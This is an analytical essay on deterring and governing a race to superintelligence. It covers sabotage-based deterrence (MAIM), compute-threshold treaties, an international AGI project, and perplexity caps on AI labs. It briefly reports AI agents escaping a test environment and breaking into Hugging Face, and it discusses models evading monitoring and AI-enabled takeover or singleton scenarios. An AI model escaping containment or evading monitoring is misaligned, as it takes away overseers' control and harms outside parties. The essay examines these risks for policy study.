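In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting it make the rival too powerful to challenge. Each side would expect this of the other, so neither would dare to seek such power. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI.

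The paper does not always make clear whether it is predicting MAIM or recommending it, as Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A commenter on their article, writing as one of the paper's authors, replied that it does both. It predicts that states can spy on large AI projects and cripple them, and will have reason to. It also recommends that states keep it that way, even if new technology makes such projects easier to hide or protect.

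### Why a rival's lead would frighten a government

The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later reply to critics, lists missile defences, drones and cyberweapons that such AI might design. A good enough missile defence could by itself end nuclear deterrence, but Hendrycks and Khoja's larger concern is a state that can keep inventing new weapons faster than anyone else.

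Proponents of this kind of deterrence argue that American promises to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure a rival such as Russia. Even a well-intentioned developer might lose control of the AI, which would endanger the developer's allies as much as its enemies.

A lead of a few months could matter because of what the paper calls an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Research would no longer have to wait for people, so a state that started early might get far ahead of the others.

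Violence interdependence between nuclear powers is already intense, but each side can hurt the other. A superintelligence might let one side attack without the other being able to retaliate. This would be the safe first strike that Bostrom describes, and the winner could then form a singleton.

Wildeford and Delaney, who work on AI policy, doubt that a lead in AI would bring such dominance, because the gap between rivals might stay small, spies might steal the finished model, and states could harden their nuclear forces. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also argues that some nuclear weapons would probably survive an AI-enabled first strike. By Waltz's reasoning, even a few would deter an attack. Total dominance is therefore less certain than *Superintelligence Strategy* implies, but a government may still act out of fear that a rival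 will achieve it.

### From spying to strikes on data centres

States would begin with espionage. If a rival's project looked dangerous, they could covertly interfere with it to make it fail or perform badly. The next steps would be open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on the data centres that house the computers on which companies train and run AI, and then ordinary war.

Hendrycks and Khoja think today's projects are highly vulnerable to sabotage. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most companies guard their secrets poorly, and a powerful state could delay the supply of the best chips for months or years.

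Without preparation, states might attack in a panic or hit the wrong target. The paper therefore recommends that governments say in advance what would provoke each step, build data centres far from cities so that an attack need not kill civilians, and learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs chatbots.

The more ambitious measures need cooperation. States would open their data centres to inspection, with AI doing part of the checking, and might set up joint off-switches for AI projects. The paper draws parallels with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, and the ABM Treaty, which deliberately kept both superpowers vulnerable.

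### A threat against a project

MAIM is a threat to wreck an AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence is a threat to destroy a country after it attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They are therefore not troubled by the objection that a victim might not know who had sabotaged it, since the sabotage would stop the project either way.

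A smaller threat is easier to believe but deters less. In 2025 Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation, argued that a state that halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. If they are right, a government threatened with sabotage has little to lose by continuing its programme.

Suppose a state racing to superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of getting past the saboteurs. If being caught would leave it no worse off than giving up, it should always try. It should hold back only if being caught would leave it worse off by more than a quarter of the value of the prize, because an 80 per cent chance of that loss outweighs a 20 per cent chance of the gain. The loss includes wasted hardware and the risk of war. In a nuclear attack, it includes the attacker's own cities.

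Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would be useful even against a state that kept racing, because they would push it towards less risky methods and make it spend money on protection instead of research. If it still refused to talk, other states would at least know its intentions. This is a reasonable case for obstructing a race, but in making it they give up part of the claim that MAIM would deter one.

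Fear of retaliation could also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. MAIM's defenders count only the few data centres that train the most advanced models. Those are the right targets for interrupting one training run, but a country with hundreds of other sites could start again.

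### Could anyone see it coming?

Satellites can detect a missile launch within about a minute, but a breakthrough in AI may not be visible from outside at all, as the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies can count chips and photograph data centres but can easily miss a better algorithm. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had built far more cheaply than the leading American ones. Spying also creates suspicion, since an agent sent to measure a rival's progress can also steal the rival's work.

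Even outsiders invited to study an AI company find its progress hard to judge, and a foreign intelligence service would have much less access. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how far AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, finds that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

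A government could start a war over a false alarm even if it is rational and knows how reliable its spies are, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any given year that a rival is making a bid for dominance. Spies detect a bid 90 per cent of the time, and they raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. The probability that an alarm is real is then 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or about 27 per cent, so nearly three alarms in four are false. But a government that thinks being dominated is four times as bad as the consequences of an attack should attack anyway, if it expects the attack to work.

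### Where is the red line?

A nuclear attack is a single, unmistakable event, but Wildeford and Delaney argue that a country can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify attacking it. They call this the "salami slicing problem."

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without people, is a usable red line because it would clearly warrant disruption. Another critic, David Abecassis, objects that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months or years, and that states able to inspect one another could agree on earlier red lines.

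They also argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws use vague words like "reasonable" and still constrain people.

The legal example supports the case for MAIM less than it seems to. Under MAIM, each government would decide for itself what is reasonable, in secret and before the event, whereas a court usually decides after the event and after hearing both sides.

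The research also seems to be drifting towards the line. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic. People still direct the research, but if AI takes over a little more of it each month, there may be no particular day on which a recursion begins.

### Does striking first pay?

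Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, because deterrence held in the Cold War when neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. He and his RAND colleagues predicted "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". According to Arnold, MAIM might fail because each side expects to be attacked if it looks close to success, and so has a reason to attack before then.

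The comment defending the paper offers a partial answer. Sabotaging a rival's project does not stop the rival from sabotaging yours, so a first strike gives less protection than it would against an enemy's missiles. But Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked its project could then block the sabotage. The country that is behind may therefore have only a limited time in which sabotage would work, the same kind of pressure Germany faced in August 1914.

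Hendrycks and Khoja's broadest reply is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come with any race to superintelligence. Poor information and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even if nobody had published a doctrine. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it had no other way to disrupt its rivals. They are largely right. To show that MAIM is a bad idea, a critic also has to offer something safer.

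### Harden the data centres or leave them exposed?

Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would watch the other closely and avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would protect themselves by dispersing and defending data centres and preparing for cyberattacks and AI-designed diseases. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience. They propose neither limiting the race nor trying to win it.

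Hardening data centres is the opposite of what MAIM advises. Many nuclear strategists wanted to protect missiles, so that nobody would gain by striking first, and to leave cities exposed, so that nobody would dare to start a war. A data centre is like a city in that the enemy threatens to destroy it, but it may also be like a missile, as the source of the power to dominate. Hardening it makes an attack less tempting but also lets its owner race with less fear.

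Whether states should harden data centres against sabotage depends on how suddenly AI could bring dominance. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with many discoveries needing years of testing and manufacturing before they become useful. If so, hardening is probably the safer policy. But if recursive self-improvement could produce a decisive lead within months, hardened data centres would leave rivals no way to stop it short of war.

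### How much of this is negarchy?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr call a threat to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the bid for total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. Both claims could be true, and no authority above the two states exists to judge between them, which is what Deudney means by anarchy.

Other parts of the proposal go further. The classification below applies Deudney's terms to MAIM and is not his.

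| Part of the proposal | What it would be |
|---|---|
| Each state threatens to sabotage the other's project | Anarchy with mutual vulnerability |
| Governments discuss red lines and escalation | Still anarchy, with fewer misunderstandings |
| States agree not to hide or shield data centres | Co-binding, as in the ABM Treaty |
| States accept inspectors in their data centres | Co-binding, as in New START |
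| States control off-switches jointly | Divided control, the part closest to negarchy |
| Each state punishes breaches by sabotage | Anarchy again, since no common body decides |

Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, while more stable forms include verification and enforcement. A form with verification and enforcement would be a partial negarchy, perhaps stronger than New START if the off-switches worked, but the minimal form is not a negarchy.

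Deterrence by sabotage would still need a common rule about AI itself. A red line that Washington announces to Beijing is an ultimatum unless Washington accepts it too. Hendrycks and Khoja report that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, so the American government would have to stop its own companies from doing what it threatened to attack in China.

They expect deterrence to lead towards such agreements, because states rarely accept inspection without a strong reason. The history of arms control gives this some support, since the Soviet Union and the United States signed SALT I only after each could destroy the other. But data-centre inspectors also learn where the targets are and how well they are protected, so a government that expects sabotage has good reason to refuse inspection, as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

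The comparison with Iran shows another difficulty, because the United States could attack Iranian nuclear sites but Iran could not attack American ones. Between unequal states, preventive sabotage is closer to Deudney's asymmetrical binding than to co-binding. If only two or three countries could sabotage AI projects, they would set the limits for everyone else.

### How long would the vulnerability stay mutual?

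The United States and China can probably each disrupt the other's projects today, though not equally well. Arnold thinks China can spy more easily, because American laboratories have lax security and Chinese firms work closely with a secretive state. The United States can restrict China's supply of advanced chips.

This may change quickly. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could spread training over many sites or put it underground, and better algorithms may need less hardware. Sabotage might spoil a model's training, but the finished model is a set of files, and once copies exist in many places, bombing one data centre doesn't destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

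A small gap in ability would make those years safer. If China can soon match whatever America builds, America has less hope of dominating China, and China has less reason for a desperate attack. IAPS stresses that reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not by itself bring supremacy, which depends on the difference in capability. A small gap also means that if a coup or a reckless government captured one country's AI, others would have comparable systems to resist with. But it lets each side keep hoping to win, which encourages both to keep racing.

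Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured one version of the gap. Open-weight models are ones that anybody can download and run. On 3 December 2026, the best of them was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index that combines several tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. When Kimi came out on 4 November, the gap was only 64 days, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

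Other measures put open models further behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results from 17 benchmarks and estimates a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so the figure of three months may understate Kimi's lag.

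The same three months would matter much more if progress sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

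In this example, a leader starts with a lead of three months of progress at the old pace. The table shows its lead a year later, in the same unit, if the follower does not speed up, and if the follower speeds up as much as the leader but stays three calendar months behind.

| Leader's pace compared with before | Follower keeps the old pace | Follower speeds up equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 4 months | 3 months |
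| 1.4 times | 8 months | 4 months |
| 2 times | 15 months | 6 months |
| 2.9 times | 26 months | 9 months |

So a doubled pace turns a modest lead into a large one only if the rival doesn't speed up too. The table also holds each pace constant, whereas the paper's concern is a pace that keeps rising. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but nobody knows whether it will. The table doesn't account for a follower catching up by copying published methods or stealing a model.

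Neither Raschka nor METR measured the balance of power between the two countries. Raschka compared models that the public can use, and he warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which applies to Chinese companies as well as American ones. METR studied one American company, mostly looking at tasks with clear answers, and did not estimate how much AI is speeding up research in China. Test scores don't show how soon either army could turn a better model into a better weapon, or whether a government would risk war to stop the other.

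Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers go faster. A rival government would want that same evidence to judge whether a three-month lead was about to become permanent.

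## Proposals of 2025 and 2026 for agreed limits on AI

A government that relies on sabotage has to guess how close its rivals are to a breakthrough. An agreement could replace some of the guessing with inspections and common limits. People drafted several such agreements in 2025 and 2026, and the drafts differ mainly in who would accept the limits. States could limit one another, a group of states could build the most advanced AI together and forbid everyone else to build it, or the leading companies could agree on limits among themselves.

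### A treaty that counts arithmetic

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a detailed draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a worldwide coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, a figure many experts give, would justify stopping.

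The treaty would limit training, in which computers adjust the numbers (weights) that determine how a model behaves. It would measure training in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring, using only techniques on an approved list |
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
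| More than 10^23 of further training on an existing model | Banned |

These limits are strict enough to stop anyone from training another model with as much computation as DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they treat all their numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise.

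Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Smaller clusters would be exempt because they are supposed to be too slow to matter. This rule protects the main ceiling of 10^24 operations much better than the lower limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed would need four years to perform 10^24 operations, but only about five months to reach the limit on further training of an existing model and two weeks to pass 10^22 operations.

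Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections on demand. Inspectors would have continuous access to the large facilities, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report what each chip was doing. The coalition would treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Like the 1946 rule about uranium mines, this rule spares inspectors from judging anyone's intentions.

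### Why a model is harder to guard than plutonium

A careful accountant will notice if a thief takes five kilograms of plutonium from a stockpile, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original where it was. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Once a copy is out, inspectors can't count it or be sure that anyone has destroyed it.

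Scher and colleagues would therefore control the chips, which people can't copy and only a few companies can make. Chip controls work well against large projects. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 26,000 H100s for three months at half speed. The chips would cost about $800 million and use as much electricity as 30,000 American homes, so a foreign intelligence agency would have a good chance of finding them.

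A run just over the 10^24 ceiling would be much easier to hide. It would need about 260 chips for the same three months, worth about $8 million, and they could be kept in an ordinary office building. Whether that matters depends on how good a model 260 chips can produce, which changes every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 260 chips to train now would take only 16 in about two and a half years, and anyone may own 16 chips without monitoring.

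For this reason the treaty would also ban research into better ways of building general AI. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, so governments could interview them and reward whistleblowers. This may be the weakest part of the verification, because an interviewer can find out where a researcher works but is unlikely to discover an idea that the researcher keeps secret. The consultants of 1946 also disliked the idea of tracking scientists, but nuclear weapons at least require uranium, which inspectors can monitor as it is mined.

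Counting operations has also become a worse way to judge a model's ability. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining) and then improve it in other ways. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining took 90 to 99 per cent of the computation when the European Union drafted its AI Act, but the other methods now contribute much more. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already pointed out that laws in America, Europe and China were largely based on the assumption that AI would improve through bigger pretraining, just as companies were turning to models that spend longer reasoning about each answer.

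The halt may also come too late. Scher and colleagues want it to begin before anyone trains AI that can do a large part of AI research, because after that inspectors would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that such AI is close or already exists. An inspector can tell fairly easily that a data centre is running a finished model, but would have to read the model's output to find out whether it is answering customers or designing its successor.

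### Two governments with a veto

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the coalition. It would decide by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the coalition's technical body. The head of that body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The vetoes address the Soviet fear of 1946 that the other side would control an international authority. They also weaken inspection. On-demand inspections need the council's approval, so either government could apparently block one on its own territory under the current wording of the draft's third article. The draft partly makes up for this by supporting each country's own spying and satellite surveillance, which the other cannot veto.

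Other countries would get no vote unless the council admitted them. Yet a country that stayed out of the treaty could not have any AI chips that might help to build superintelligence. In Deudney's terms, the United States and China would co-bind each other and bind all other countries asymmetrically.

If inspectors or spies found a violation, the members would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. They could then disrupt the project, which would turn MAIM's threat into a way to enforce a treaty.

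### A joint project modelled on a satellite company

Some people think building advanced AI together would be easier than stopping everyone from building it. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes an international project with a monopoly, in law or in practice, on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. He also wants the project to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

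He takes the design from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project, a military programme, or CERN, a physics laboratory, because people will probably use AGI mostly for business.

Members owned Intelsat in proportion to what they invested. When it began in 1964, the American company Comsat held about 61 per cent and managed the satellites. The other members disliked this, and under new rules that took effect in 1973 no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes.

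In MacAskill's plan, a small group of democracies would found the AGI project, and nobody outside it could train the most advanced models. Votes would again depend on ownership, with 52 per cent for the United States. Forethought explains in its introduction to the series that the United States would run the project day to day and other members would have real influence over only a few decisions. This is meant to make the plan acceptable to the US government and keep committees from stalling it.

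With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States would win any decision that needed a simple majority, even if all the other members opposed it. If a decision needed two thirds, the United States would need another 15 per cent, and the other members could block it by voting together. How much restraint the plan provides therefore depends on which decisions need more than a simple majority.

The members would also share control of the computers and the model's weights. They could encrypt the weights and divide the key among several governments, much as Deudney would divide launch codes. But a locked missile still deters, whereas a model has to run to be useful, and while it runs the chips normally hold the weights in readable form. The government hosting the data centre could therefore send in soldiers to seize the model once the others had supplied their parts of the key.

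Members of an AGI project could instead each host a complete copy of the model, much as the consultants of 1946 proposed spreading atomic plants among countries. But a thief needs only one copy, so each additional site makes theft easier. Giving each member a fragment that is useless by itself avoids this danger, but then any member can stop the project by withholding its fragment.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a centralized project plan for stolen weights and internal power grabs, and that it separate the staff who measure risks from those who manage them. These are sensible precautions against a few plotters, but they would do much less against a government that held most of the votes and had the data centres on its soil.

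### A shared limit for companies

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. He thought none had made enough progress on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) or on monitoring what models do. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already paused part of its development because its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for other developers.

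On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents such limits as a way to preserve human control while companies keep building smarter AI. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

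They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, as Pachocki (2026) had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a better model has a lower perplexity. Suppose a text continues with three words to which the model had given probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, so on average the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

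A limit on perplexity has the advantage over a limit on operations that it accounts for better algorithms. If a company finds an algorithm that gets more out of the same chips, perplexity falls while the operation count stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of computing power.

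Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of common limits and publishes Anthropic's loss figures, but he sees three drawbacks in relying on loss.

First, perplexity measures only pretraining. Much of the recent progress comes from the reinforcement learning that follows, which rewards a model for tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall ability. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports a comparison from Kaplan's article between o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

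Kaplan also objects that companies could cheat by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss while barely weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to every word containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to distinguish from honest research.

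He also fears that the limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where he thinks the risk of misbehaviour is greater. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage, and according to Phoenix, the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

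Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, ability has risen about 52 per cent as fast as among the best open models overall (likely range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held at the leading laboratories, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months. That delay would be useful, but Kaplan's argument suggests it would be shorter in practice, because companies would put more effort into improvements the cap did not restrict.

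Larsen and colleagues think a cap on perplexity would still be better than none, if a reasonable outside party judged compliance. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. The first company to break the agreement, or to steal the others' discoveries, could then very quickly reach the point it would have reached without the cap.

The companies would also have to worry about developers outside the agreement. OpenAI's *AI policy window* predicts that models from around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach today's best. The strongest open-weight model is about three months behind, so if only a few American companies paused, they could lose most of their lead within a few months.

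### When an agreement to slow down is illegal

American law may forbid AI companies to agree to slow down. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, accusing them of conspiring to do so (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their claim rests mostly on the events of 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress gives subscribers less for their money.

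The plaintiffs accept that a company may decide alone to slow down. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to what the complaint calls "collective restraint", which is very close to how Deudney proposes to achieve security.

The suit may well fail, because publicly praising a rival's essay is not obviously a contract. An agreement with numerical limits would be easier to attack. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an agreement among professional engineers not to bid against one another on price, and rejected their defence that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Companies that lose such cases may have to pay three times the damage they caused, so even a modest chance of losing may keep them from signing an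 agreement.

The law exists for good reason, since companies that meet to agree on a safe pace can also agree to keep out newcomers. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that private deals among powerful firms are themselves a danger to the public. A government could meet both concerns by approving particular limits and checking that the companies did nothing else together. Amodei had asked for something similar, writing that the government should mediate the talks "or at least enable" them.

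### Five questions for each design

| Question | Treaty between states | Joint project | Company limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much can the members harm one another, and how fast? | Within an hour by nuclear weapons, and perhaps within months by a lead in AI | Little while they remain allies, but a rival outside faces the same dangers as under the treaty | They have no armies, but one company's mistake could harm everyone |
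| Who holds the means of force? | Each state keeps its chips and models, under inspection | The project holds the model, and members share control of the weights | Each company keeps its own |
| What binds the members? | A treaty, inspectors and fear of the other side | Ownership, votes and the need for one another's keys | A public promise |
| What binds the common authority? | An American and a Chinese veto | Other members' influence over a few decisions | There is no authority |
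| What happens after a breach? | Sanctions, then sabotage, by whichever states choose to act | Depends on who breaks the rules: America could outvote anyone else | Nobody has said |

The treaty looks better able to restrain small countries than its two founders. If China broke the rules, the council could not act without China's consent, so the United States would have to decide alone whether to accept the breach, copy it or attack. It would have to decide quickly, because the treaty leaves large data centres standing so that people can keep using AI. A government that expelled the inspectors from one with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks. By contrast, Baruch thought that a country seizing an atomic plant might need up to a year to make a bomb. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and note that scrapping the chips and the factories would extend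 the warning to a decade or more but would sacrifice much of today's useful AI.

The joint project has the opposite weakness, because it could enforce its rules too well. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) lists several things that might happen after someone builds AGI, one of which is that not much changes, partly because competitors soon catch up. A project with a monopoly is meant to prevent competitors from catching up. If it succeeded, one organisation would control the most capable AI in the world and could use it to find and stop anybody who tried to build a rival. This organisation would meet most of Bostrom's definition of a singleton, and the American government would direct it with a majority of the votes.

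MacAskill intends the monopoly to be temporary, and Intelsat gives him some support, since the United States did give up its majority there. But the United States needed the other members' money and telephone traffic. A country with AGI might need its partners much less each year, so they would have to secure their share of control at the start. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own satellite network, Intersputnik, in 1971. China could do the same with AI, and it would see a ban on training outside the project as an ultimatum from a group of democracies.

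### What governments said in 2026

On the day of OpenAI's proposal, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. None of these would limit how capable AI may become, although such a limit would be hard to verify without disclosure and independent checks. The G20 includes China, Russia and the United States and works by consensus, so any of them could weaken the text. In December, Burnham indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI law.

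The Chinese government has been friendlier to international bodies. In July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, with headquarters in Shanghai. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. That month the state planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards. China's leaders evidently let people discuss the danger in official publications, but letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres would be a much bigger step.

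The United States government has openly opposed global limits on AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked for more international control than his government had been willing to consider. A year after Kratsios spoke, Altman told the same council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* describes an earlier post in which Altman and Pachocki asked for an international body able to slow development.

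### Would a great power ever sign?

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and sceptics have good reasons to think that it never will. The treaty would require the United States to give up its lead and China to agree to stay behind. If Gray was right about arms control, the two countries will accept limits only once they no longer need them. Unlike nuclear warheads, AI makes money, and the owners of this huge industry can lobby against limits. Inspectors would also learn trade secrets and the location of targets.

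Supporters answer that superintelligence endangers its owner. Secretly keeping extra warheads makes a country stronger, whereas one that secretly builds an AI it cannot control may be the first to suffer. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values winning the race at 100, a halt by both sides at 50, losing at 0 and a catastrophe that kills everyone at −1,000. If cheating on the halt would lead to either victory or catastrophe, its expected value would be 100(1 − p) − 1,000p, where p is the chance of catastrophe. This is better than 50 only if p is below about 4.5 per cent.

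A government that put the chance at 10 per cent would keep to the halt even without inspectors, while one that put it at 1 per cent would cheat if it could. Neither can be sure what the other believes, so both would want inspections anyway. A government that expects its rival to race regardless may decide to race too, even if it is badly frightened. The sceptics are therefore right about governments that think the danger is small, but may be wrong if governments come to see it as large at the same time.

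Constantin reports that 1,134 employees of AI companies backed a joint statement in July 2026. Huamani describes it as asking the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development. The signatories wrote of "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone, which gives them a reason to want a rule that also binds their competitors.

Scher and colleagues would start with transparency and confidence-building, and add limits as trust and alarm grew. OpenAI and Anthropic took a small step of this kind when they published loss figures that they would normally hide from each other. They gave up some secrecy, but neither had to stop training anything, and no Chinese company took part.
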